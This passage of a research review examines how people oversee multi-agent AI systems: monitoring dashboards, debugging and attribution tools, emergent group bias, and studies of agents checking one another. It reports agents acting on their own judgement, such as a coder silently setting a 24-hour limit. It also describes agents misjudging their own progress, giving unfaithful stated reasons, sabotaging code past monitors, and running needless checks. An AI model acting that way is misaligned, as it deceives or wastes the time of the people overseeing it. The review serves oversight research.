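| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress (1–7) | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Found tracking the agents mentally demanding (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Throughput rose by 63 percent, and the maximum number of agents people ran at once rose by about one. The differences in the last two rows were not significant. A trial with 16 people could easily miss a small improvement in control, but any improvement was probably much smaller than the gains of about 2.6 points in noticing agents and following progress.

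The extra speed can't be credited to the dashboard alone, because the trial tested the whole system and a language model did much of the planning. Six of the eight participants who used the tool first said they later applied what they had learned from it when working without it, for example by asking which tasks would change the same file. This probably reduced the measured benefit.

### Why knowing an agent's progress is not enough

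A developer who knows an agent has finished still has to judge whether it did the right thing, which requires the original request, the code and some idea of why the agent made its choices. If the coder in the password project had worked under ParallelPilot, its card would have turned green without ever turning yellow over the time limit, because the coder set the limit to 24 hours without asking.

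The trial did not measure how well participants judged the agents' work. Participants did not have to review code, and the researchers counted a ticket as complete after a light check that the reported changes were in the code. A mistake such as a password reset with 24-hour links might therefore have passed. When asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

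Some participants thought they understood the work less well with the tool. Two explained that when they switched between windows without it, they refreshed their memory by working out what each agent had done. Another noticed "a tendency to just keep going forward" instead of questioning the agent. Still, 14 of the 16 preferred ParallelPilot to their usual setup.

The coding sessions were also separate agents that exchanged no messages. Two tickets in each app required changes to the same file, and one ticket built on another, so one agent's code could affect another's work. But participants never had to discover that one agent had misinformed another.

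*Managing Multi-Agent Research Systems* (Kitano, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard for overseeing agents that coordinate with one another. According to Long and colleagues, a six-week deployment with three research agents running at once showed that parallel work adds to the burden of oversight. Users could not manage the "overwhelming information", so the researchers sorted the agents' records into categories. The deployment lasted far longer than the ParallelPilot trial, but Long and colleagues' account of it includes no measure of whether the dashboard helped people catch mistakes.

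### Changing a message and running the agents again

When agents interact, the fault may lie in a message between them. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool that saves the state of every agent before each message. A developer can go back, edit what one agent told another, and let the group continue from there to see what happens.

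They tested it with Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an orchestrator directs four other agents that browse the web, read files, write code and run it. The researchers chose two questions that the agents consistently got wrong. One was how many times the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 had batted that season. The agents exchanged 71 messages before answering this question and 90 before answering the other.

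In the first part of the study, six people looked for the errors in both runs. They used AGDebugger for one run and a version without rewinding for the other, and had 15 minutes for each. They spent about 10 minutes reading before they tried any edits. They described the errors equally well with both versions, although five of the six preferred the full tool.

In the second part, eight other people received a list of those errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer on one of the questions. Only two succeeded. One told the agents to sort the table of players before reading off the result, and the other suggested using code instead of searching the web. Both edited messages near the start of the conversation. Later edits may have had less effect because the agents were still responding to everything that came before.

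More than half of the 24 edits made an instruction more specific, which suggests that people often blamed the instructions that one agent gave another. The second part had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether two successes out of eight was better than people would have done without the tool. Participants valued the ability to rewind, rating it 4.9 out of 5, but this doesn't show that it led to better repairs.

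The developers also had trouble telling whether an edit had worked, since a language model may respond differently each time. If a correct edit makes the agents succeed half the time, a developer who tries it once has a 50 percent chance of seeing it fail and may discard a good fix. With three tries, the chance of seeing only failures falls to 12.5 percent.

AGDebugger would help with the password project once the supervisor suspected a problem with the time limit. They could go back to the planner's brief, add "one hour", and check whether the new links expired on time. Finding the fault would be harder, because participants in the study knew that the agents' answers were wrong, while the supervisor has a working password reset and a favourable review. Rewinding also can't undo some of an agent's actions, such as sending an email.

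### Summaries that lead back to the log

Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DiLLS*, also worked with Magentic-One but tried to reduce how much people had to read. Their tool queries a run with plain-language questions and arranges the answers in layers. The top layer shows the agents' plans and which steps succeeded. The layer below shows the orchestrator's instructions and a summary of what each agent did in response. Clicking one of these opens the relevant part of the log.

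Twelve people who had built multi-agent systems each examined one failed run with DiLLS and another with a chronological log, with 20 minutes for each. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. With DiLLS, they were also more confident in their findings (4.50 out of 5, compared with 3.42) and found the work less demanding.

People who used DiLLS also agreed with each other more. Three people examined each run with each tool, and all three reported the same failure in 58 percent of cases with DiLLS and 20 percent with the log. They may have agreed more because they understood the runs better, or because DiLLS marks the steps that failed and they followed the same marks. The paper compares their reports with each other rather than with an independent list of errors, so it doesn't show how many of the reported failures were real or how many failures everyone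 missed.

The benefit was clearest for bad plans and skipped steps, which are easy to see in an outline. The missing hour is a different kind of failure, because one agent gave another incomplete instructions. A summary could easily leave out the same detail and mention only that the planner had asked for expiring links.

Access to the log matters because it lets people check the agents' assessments of their own work. In one participant's case, the agents had changed their plan and wrongly judged that they were making progress. She could see little improvement, and when she looked at the details, she found that they had not considered everything they had learned under the earlier plans.

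### Do agents make their supervisors worse?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the way companies currently build and deploy agents impedes effective oversight. They say users have to pursue their own goal while approving actions and judging steps that agents produce faster than anyone can review, and that users cope by taking shortcuts. They cite work by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The second assumption would have failed in the password project, where the faulty code passed its tests.

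In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the occasions when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired users approve plans that read well, developers train models on those approvals, and the models learn to write plans that are even easier to approve.

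Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both developers and organisations. Developers should require some useful effort from users, for example by asking them to record their own view before they see the agent's. Organisations should give supervisors breaks, rotate them between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools would help, but deny that tools alone can fix problems such as the fatigue of approving actions for hours.

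The tool trials don't contradict this, because people worked for only 15 to 30 minutes at a time, too briefly to lose a skill, and in the debugging studies they knew there was something to find. A real supervisor has to keep checking even after many good results. One participant in the ParallelPilot trial reported "not thinking as hard" with the tool, the kind of disengagement Mitchell and colleagues fear.

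The trials show that more information does not always mean more work. People who used DiLLS reported more failures with less effort, and people who used ParallelPilot noticed more of what needed their attention. These gains are a reason to doubt that agents must overwhelm their supervisors, though neither trial measured whether people would accept a plausible mistake.

The evidence that supervisors get worse over time is also weaker than the evidence that they take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues draw partly on self-reports and on research about delegating work to AI, such as writing essays with a language model. Reviewing an agent's work is different. A developer who reviews code all day may get worse at writing it but better at spotting mistakes. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential risk and do not demonstrate it.

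Their advice can still be compatible with tools that save effort. ParallelPilot mostly removes bookkeeping, which has little value in itself. A tool could remove bookkeeping and also ask the supervisor to list the essential requirements before showing them the planner's brief. A supervisor who had just written "links expire after one hour" would be more likely to notice that the brief didn't mention it.

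### Four ways to show a group of agents

Tools can show a supervisor every message, a graph of which agents influenced which, a summary written by the orchestrator, or nothing until there is an alert. No trial seems to have compared all four, so any comparison has to draw on separate studies with different tasks and participants.

| Display | What it shows in the password project | Evidence from people | Cost in attention |
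|---|---|---|---|
| Full message log | The incomplete brief, among many other messages | People can diagnose failures with it, but reported fewer than with DiLLS | High, and grows with every message |
| Graph of influence | Work passing from planner to coder to reviewer | No direct test with interacting agents | Low for a few agents, but grows with the number of connections |
| Orchestrator's summary | A working password reset that the reviewer approved | Indirect, from layered summaries that people could check | Low, unless the supervisor checks it |
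| Alerts only | Nothing, or a notice that the work is finished | People notice agents that stop or ask for help, but can miss silent mistakes | Very low until an alert arrives |

The full log is the only one of these displays certain to contain the planner's brief, but it can be too long to read in the time available. The two logs in the AGDebugger study had 6,368 and 7,230 words, which would take 27 and 30 minutes to read at 238 words a minute, an average reading speed that Long and colleagues cite. Participants had 15 minutes for each. Reading along while agents work would be even harder. Long and colleagues cite measurements suggesting that a coding agent writes roughly six to nine times as fast as an adult reads, so three agents would produce 19 to 26 minutes of reading every minute.

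A graph could direct the supervisor to the right part of the log. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) found that groups with different communication patterns tend to fail in different ways, which suggests that knowing the pattern could help with diagnosis. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) proposes a system for making coordination between agents easier to understand and control, and notes that few designs do this for ordinary users. In the ParallelPilot trial, people's ratings of how well they understood task dependencies rose from 3.44 to 5.50 out of 7. However, ParallelPilot's graph shows only how tasks depend on one another, not how agents influenced one another during the work.

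A graph would reveal the missing hour only if it also showed which of the supervisor's requirements each message contained. The software would then have to match phrases with the same meaning, such as "one hour" and "60 minutes", and a mistake could make it miss a dropped requirement or report one that was never dropped.

Of the displays that describe the work itself, a summary by the orchestrator takes the least effort to read, but it can include only the information the orchestrator has and selects. *Designing The Internet of Agents* (Scibelli, Gonzalez Papaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a travel planner in which one agent books a hotel, a second cancels it and books a cheaper one, and a third schedules meetings around the first booking. An orchestrator might report that the hotel is booked and the meetings are scheduled. Both statements would be true, but the traveller could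 have a meeting on the wrong side of town. Scibelli and colleagues propose a separate agent that filters and orders the other agents' output for the user. They have not tested it, and it could also filter out the conflict between the new hotel and the meetings.

The experiment by Mercado and colleagues gives encouraging evidence for having a single agent speak for a fleet of vehicles, but that agent was explaining plans it had made itself. The evidence for DiLLS is more relevant to interacting agents. Unlike an ordinary orchestrator's summary, however, DiLLS separates the orchestrator's instructions from the other agents' results and links both to the log. Its success supports giving people summaries they can check, but it doesn't show that they can rely on whatever the orchestrator tells them.

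Alerts save the most attention, and they suit problems that software can detect. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how people respond when there is no alert. They had 36 people complete programming tasks with a single coding agent, whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made a check fail, and sometimes had a defect that passed the checks. People readily identified the faulty code when a check failed. They often missed defects that passed the checks while feeling confident, and some misread visible evidence of a defect.

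People may also fail to act on alerts. Long and colleagues describe a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 percent failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56 percent accepted the malicious code. Some said they "didn't dwell on" the alerts.

An alert system would have to compare the planner's brief with the supervisor's request and flag any missing requirement to catch the missing hour. This would take almost no effort from the supervisor when the briefs were complete. But planners routinely shorten requests, usually harmlessly, and the supervisor would soon learn to ignore a system that flagged every omission.

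## Tests on the agents alone: tracing and explaining what a group did

The tools in these trials show people what agents did. Researchers can also study, without human participants, whether any record contains a true explanation of the result. They can run the same agents hundreds of times, change one thing and see whether the outcome changes.

### A bias that no single agent shows

Emergent behaviour is the hardest case because nobody can find it by examining the agents one at a time. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) reports an example in which 24 copies of one language model play a naming game. At each step, a program picks two agents at random, and each names a letter from the same list. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent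 sees only its own choices, its partners' choices and its points won or lost in its last five rounds. The instructions describe a two-player game and never mention a larger group, and nothing rewards the whole group for agreeing.

The groups agreed even with ten letters to choose from. The researchers then cut the list to Q and M. Agents with no history chose the two letters about equally often, but the groups chose one more often than the other.

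| Model | Agents with no history that chose M | Groups that settled on M, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 |

Of the four results, only Claude's could be luck, since 40 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 percent of the time. The Llama 3.1 groups might have amplified a preference too small to detect in single agents, because even a slight preference decides the outcome in the standard mathematical model of this game. That would not explain the Llama 3 result, since those agents leaned slightly towards Q on their own but their groups settled on M every time.

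The bias came from how agents responded to particular histories. A Llama 3.1 agent that had just matched its partner almost always repeated its letter, and one that had just failed almost always switched. These habits were nearly the same for both letters, but a difference appeared after two failures in a row. An agent that had failed with M and then Q chose M in the third round 84.8 percent of the time. An agent that had failed with Q and then M chose Q only 45.1 percent of the time. Across all the likely histories, agents chose M 56.3 percent of the time in the third round. From then on, agents matched on M more often, which made them more likely to choose it again.

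A test of one agent with an empty memory therefore misses the bias, but the agents' individual behaviour can still explain it. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words for every possible memory. Simulations of groups built from these probabilities closely matched groups of real language models. So the members' behaviour in every situation the group could create, combined with the rule for who meets whom, explained the group's behaviour. This qualifies the argument by Zhu and colleagues that explanations of the members don't add up to an explanation of the group.

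The method depends on the game being tiny. Two words and two players give four possible outcomes per round, so a memory of five rounds has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible contents. The coder at the software company could have almost any text in its history, so nobody could measure its response to every possible history.

A group's size can also change what it does. Flint and colleagues tested four models on 11 pairs of words. Single agents running on one Llama model preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Agents running on GPT-4o had no clear preference between "White" and "African", yet the share of groups settling on "African" rose from 63 percent to 100 percent as the groups grew. An engineer who has explained how three agents behave may therefore need a new explanation for thirty.

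### Whether the models were repeating what they had read

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) argues that agents that settle on one letter may instead be reproducing a known result, because language models were probably trained on the scientific literature on coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled any existing theory. Most models recognised a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. Fewer predicted that a whole group would converge. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the program's rules for updating each agent's list of words made agreement likely from the start.

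In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answered that every model they asked thought the game involved one partner rather than a population. If agents had kept their first successful letter, as the models recommended, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed.

The critics have a good case against treating the agreement as a discovery about how societies form, but their explanation works less well for the bias. Knowledge of coordination games gives no reason to expect M rather than Q, and the update rules treat both letters alike. Their explanation also can't easily account for what happened when the researchers added agents that always played the letter the group had not settled on. In groups of 24 Claude agents, five such agents were enough to overturn an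 established convention. Among 48 Llama 3 agents, one was enough to overturn Q, but it took six to overturn M.

The dispute matters less to someone supervising agents than to social scientists. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed which letter the group would choose, whether the model learned a habit from textbooks or elsewhere.

### Groups that hold a view their members don't favour

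De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied opinions instead of letters. Each of 50 agents supported one of two positions, such as renewable energy or fossil fuels. At each step, a program picked one agent, told it what all the others currently supported and asked for its own choice. Agents remembered nothing between steps. The researchers tried nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, and one formula fitted almost all of them:

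P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

P is the probability that an agent picks the first opinion. The balance of opinion, m, runs from −1, when everyone supports the second opinion, to 1, when everyone supports the first. h is the agent's own leaning, and β is how strongly it tends to follow the majority. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1.

Suppose that β is 2 and h is 0.1. An agent facing an evenly divided group picks the first opinion about 60 percent of the time. If only 3.5 percent of the group supports the first opinion (m = −0.93), the agent picks it 3.5 percent of the time. Switches in each direction then balance out, so the group stays opposed to the opinion its members favour. With a stronger leaning of h = 0.4, no such balance exists, and the group drifts back to the first opinion.

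For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs had values of β and h that allowed a group to get stuck in this way. The figure was 60 percent for Gemini and 30 percent for ChatGPT. When the researchers started groups on the disfavoured side, the formula correctly separated the pairs whose groups stayed there from those whose groups recovered.

In another test, they temporarily added agents that never changed their minds. On one pair of opinions about gender, 35 stubborn agents shifted a group of 50, and the group kept its new view after the stubborn agents had left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. Anyone who examined the gender group afterwards would find ordinary agents agreeing with one another, and could not tell why they had settled on that view without a record going back to when the stubborn agents were present.

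De Marzo and colleagues call these stuck groups "misaligned", meaning only that the group ended up opposite to where it would have gone from an even split. The agents exchanged no arguments, so the formula may not describe a coder and a reviewer who can give each other reasons.

### Finding the agent and the step

When a group fails at a task, its developers usually want to know which agent made the mistake and when. Working this out is called failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) proposed automating it and introduced Who&When, a benchmark of logs from failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems, with notes on each failure. Some of the systems were designed by hand and others were generated by an algorithm. A program reads each log and tries to name the agent and the step responsible.

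Identifying the step that went wrong is much harder than identifying the agent responsible. In one of the AGDebugger runs, five agents exchanged 71 messages, so a random guess would pick the right agent one time in five and the right message one time in 71. Knowing the step is also more useful, because a supervisor who learns only that the planner was at fault would still have to read everything the planner wrote to find the missing hour.

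Each benchmark also needs a rule for assigning blame, such as the one used in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. A natural rule is to blame the step that, done correctly, would have turned failure into success. But more than one step can qualify. The password links would have expired on time if the planner had put "one hour" in the brief, and also if the coder had asked which limit to use and passed the question back to the supervisor. Different rules could therefore lead to different agents being blamed for the same log, and a program's accuracy on one benchmark is a poor guide to its accuracy on another that uses a different rule.

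Researchers were still producing new benchmarks and tracing methods in 2026, so failure attribution is not yet a dependable tool. As with AGDebugger, even a perfect attribution program would help only once someone knew that the run had failed.

### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, which divides a group's success among its members, requires no definition of a mistake. An agent's share is the average amount it adds when the agents join the group one at a time, over all possible orders of joining. For a group of n agents, agent i's share is

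φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subgroup S that doesn't include agent i. v(S) is the subgroup's success rate, |S| is the number of agents in it, and the fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly those agents come before i.

Suppose the planner and coder together complete 60 percent of jobs, the coder and reviewer complete 30 percent, and all three complete 90 percent. No other combination completes any.

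| Order of joining | Planner adds | Coder adds | Reviewer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, coder, reviewer | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Planner, reviewer, coder | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Coder, planner, reviewer | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Coder, reviewer, planner | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Reviewer, planner, coder | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Reviewer, coder, planner | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.30** | **0.45** | **0.15** |

The shares add up to 0.9, the success rate of the full group. The coder gets the most because nothing works without it.

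The calculation needs a success rate for every possible subgroup, and a group of n agents has 2ⁿ of them, counting the empty one. That is 8 for three agents, 1,024 for ten and more than a trillion for forty. Each rate takes many runs to estimate. At 100 runs per subgroup, ten agents would need 102,400 runs. Engineers can reduce the number of runs by sampling some of the joining orders, but the shares are then approximate.

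They must also decide what it means to leave an agent out. If the company removed the planner, the coder would have to get its instructions another way. Sending it the supervisor's original request would restore the missing hour, and the planner might then get a negative share for that job. If the coder received no instructions, the planner would look indispensable.

Even exact shares don't explain what happened, because groups that work in completely different ways can have the same shares. If three agents work separately and complete 30, 45 and 15 percent of the jobs, with no overlap, their shares are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.15, the same as in the original group. But removing the agent with the 0.30 share lowers success from 90 percent to 60, whereas removing the planner from the original group lowers it to 30. The shares can still help a company decide where to spend money on a better model.

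### Asking a simulator what would have happened

People often explain an event by imagining what would have happened if something had been different. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a system that does this with a simulator. When a user asks why an agent did something, a language model chooses experiments to run in the simulator, such as removing an agent or forcing one to act differently, and reads the results. It can repeat this up to ten times before it writes an explanation.

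The tests of AXIS used ten simulated traffic scenes with up to five vehicles. In one scene, a car changes lanes after another car cuts in front of it and slows down to turn. AXIS can remove the other car in a simulator to check whether the first car still changes lanes. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 wrongly wrote that the other car had moved ahead and created space. With the simulator, it correctly explained that the first car had changed lanes to avoid being slowed down.

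A separate language model, Claude 3.5, evaluated the explanations instead of people. It compared each one with an expert's account and scored its correctness from 1 to 5. It also used each explanation to predict the car's goal and next action. The table shows the scores without and with the simulator.

| Model that wrote the explanation | Correctness | Goals predicted | Next actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
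| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for every model, but predictions of the next action got worse for three of the five. With no explanation, the judge predicted 56 percent of goals and 53 percent of actions, so some explanations did not help. The prediction figures in the table each have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which makes most of the individual differences uncertain.

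The correctness scores are probably also too favorable to AXIS. It produced an explanation after every round of experiments, and the researchers reported the one the judge scored highest for correctness and appeal. They did not select the comparison explanations this way. A company using AXIS would not know which round produced the best explanation.

AXIS did worse when a vehicle behaved irrationally or was hidden from view. The language models seemed to treat every driver as following the rules, so they never tried an experiment in which one didn't. The same could happen with the password project. A simulator could show that adding "one hour" to the brief changes the result, but only if the model tests that change.

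The method also needs a simulator that can start from a chosen moment and override an agent's actions, as Gyevnár and colleagues specify in a 2025 preprint of the paper. Traffic researchers have such simulators. A software company can approximate one by saving its agents' state and rerunning them, as AGDebugger does, but it can't replay a customer's reaction or a website that has since changed.

### What agents say, believe and do

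Asking agents to explain what they did takes less work than building a simulator, but is useful only if their answers are true. In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such answers in games of Texas Hold'em poker. Language-model agents played against one another and against simple programs with fixed strategies. Before each move, an agent wrote a short reason and filled in a form stating what the reason relied on. It also kept a numerical profile of every opponent, with traits such as aggressiveness and risk tolerance. Afterwards, other language models and a fixed set of rules checked the agent's statements against its move and against facts from the game, such as the pot odds (the cost of staying in the hand compared with the money to be won).

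Before any shared cards appeared, most of the agents' reasons passed the checks. After that, far more of the reasons contradicted the facts or left out something important. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents' accounts become less faithful as decisions become more complex. But the checks measure consistency, which is easier to achieve than faithfulness. They can expose a false account, but they can't confirm that an account is true, because an agent could choose a move for one reason and then justify it by correctly citing the pot odds.

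Another of their tests comes closer to showing what caused a move. The researchers raised or lowered one number in an opponent's profile, kept everything else the same and asked the agent to decide again. They repeated this 50 times for each model and direction. Changing an opponent's aggressiveness altered 26 percent of decisions, and changing its risk tolerance altered 27 percent. Nearly nine in ten of the shifts went the way one would expect. This is good evidence that agents use the profiles, but it doesn't show that an agent without written profiles forms similar beliefs about the agents around it.

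The language models that did the checking gave the agents' reasons scores that correlated only moderately with the fixed rules, at 0.29 to 0.39. They did much better at the simpler task of identifying whether an agent had over- or underestimated an opponent's trait, with all six models right at least 94 percent of the time. Their numerical scores for the same beliefs were far less consistent, with correlations from 0.12 to 0.72. Someone who uses a language model to audit other agents should therefore ask it which way an agent is wrong rather than for a score out of ten.

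TriEx needs agents to record their reasons and beliefs in a fixed format, which a company could require. It also needs independent facts to check those records against, and most office work has nothing equivalent to pot odds in poker. In the password project, the result of the check would depend on which document the company chose as its reference, because the coder's statement that 24 hours is a usual limit agrees with the brief but conflicts with the original request.

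### How agents respond to another agent's mistake

Agents that work together also must decide how much to rely on one another. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) measured this by charging agents to check one another's answers. Four agents try to escape from a room by assembling a four-part password. Each knows the answer to one puzzle. Each agent starts with four coins and can spend one to see another agent's puzzle and solve it itself. If an agent volunteers the right password, all the surviving agents escape. If the password is wrong, that agent dies, and if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random.

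Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth, D, followed a script that set which games it got right or wrong. The other agents were never told when D made a mistake, so they had to infer it from conflicting answers or a failed password. Because some models check more than others by default, Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | D always right | D wrong in the first game | Share of checks aimed at D, no memory | Share after D's mistake |
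|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 24% | 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 | 14% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 | 26% | 22% |

Four of the models checked far less once D had proved reliable. After D made a mistake, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed a much larger share of their checks at D. The two Claude models spread their checks over the whole team, which Chen describes as re-checking agents that had never made a mistake.

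The division between models is not clean. Sonnet made as many checks after D's early mistake as when D was always right, so it hardly re-checked anyone in that condition. Gemini 3.1 Pro singled out D but also checked the other agents more, about 2.0 times per game compared with 0.6 when D was always right (total checks multiplied by the share not aimed at D). Both Claude models concentrated on D when it failed in the first two games, with 53 percent of Opus's checks and 57 percent of Sonnet's going to D. When the two failures came four games apart, the figures were 37 and 24 percent. How a model distributes its checks therefore depends on the pattern of failures as well as on the model.

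Checking everything was not safe either. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the most checks and had the lowest scores in every condition. In the games with failures, 99 percent of its deaths happened because nobody volunteered a password. But the game penalises delay heavily, and a company that can wait might prefer a cautious reviewer. The experiment also used simple arithmetic puzzles and only five or ten runs per condition.

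The results also make a group's behaviour harder to explain. A reviewer that remembers the coder's earlier mistakes may treat identical code differently on different days, and a log of the current job would not show why.

### What the word "trust" leaves open

Some of these results resemble findings about people. People's distrust of one automated aid can spread to others that work perfectly, and Chen notes that people, too, lose trust faster than they regain it. These similarities may not be enough to show that theories of human trust apply to agents.

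The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, and Chen makes no claim about "trust in its fuller human sense". Chen defines trust as checking a partner less because of its record, which in Lee and See's terms is reliance rather than trust.

A simple program could also pass the test by checking every new partner, stopping after three correct answers and resuming the checks for five games whenever the partner fails. It would form "trust", lose it and slowly recover it, and would direct its checks at the right partner. We wouldn't need a theory of human attitudes to explain the program, because its rule explains everything it does. The agents in the experiment are more complicated, but the similarity between their checking and people's doesn't show that the same process produces both.

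Testing predictions specific to the human theory would give better evidence. Lee and See hold that people also base trust on how a machine works and why its designers built it. Researchers could keep D's record the same, tell agents that D runs on a different model or that its designers made it for another purpose, and see whether the agents check D more. If the agents did, researchers would still have to rule out that the models were imitating what they had read about people, the objection Barrie and Törnberg raised about the naming game.

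A separate question is whether agents rely on one another appropriately, which researchers can test without a theory of human attitudes. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built 324 scenarios in which an agent makes three decisions in a row about an imperfect partner, such as whether to delegate, check or help. They fixed every probability and cost in advance, so they could calculate the best choice at each point. Of seven newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97 percent of the scenarios. The other six did so in 57 to 82 percent.

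Their results show that checking only whether an agent responds to its partner's record can be misleading. In 36 pairs of situations that differed in the partner's history or the rules behind it, Claude Sonnet 5 always changed its choice when it should have and kept it otherwise. But both choices were the best in only 86 percent of the pairs. In one case, the best policy was to keep an ordinary contract after a partner's success and switch to one that paid for performance after a failure. Sonnet chose the performance contract after the success and an even more protective one after the failure.

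Six of the seven models also repeatedly bought tests that weren't worth their cost. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by only 0.046 on average, but every model except Sol bought it. In 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to test, the seven models bought a total of 108 tests. More than half of those could not have reduced later costs at all. A supervisor who saw such tests in a log might mistake them for careful work.
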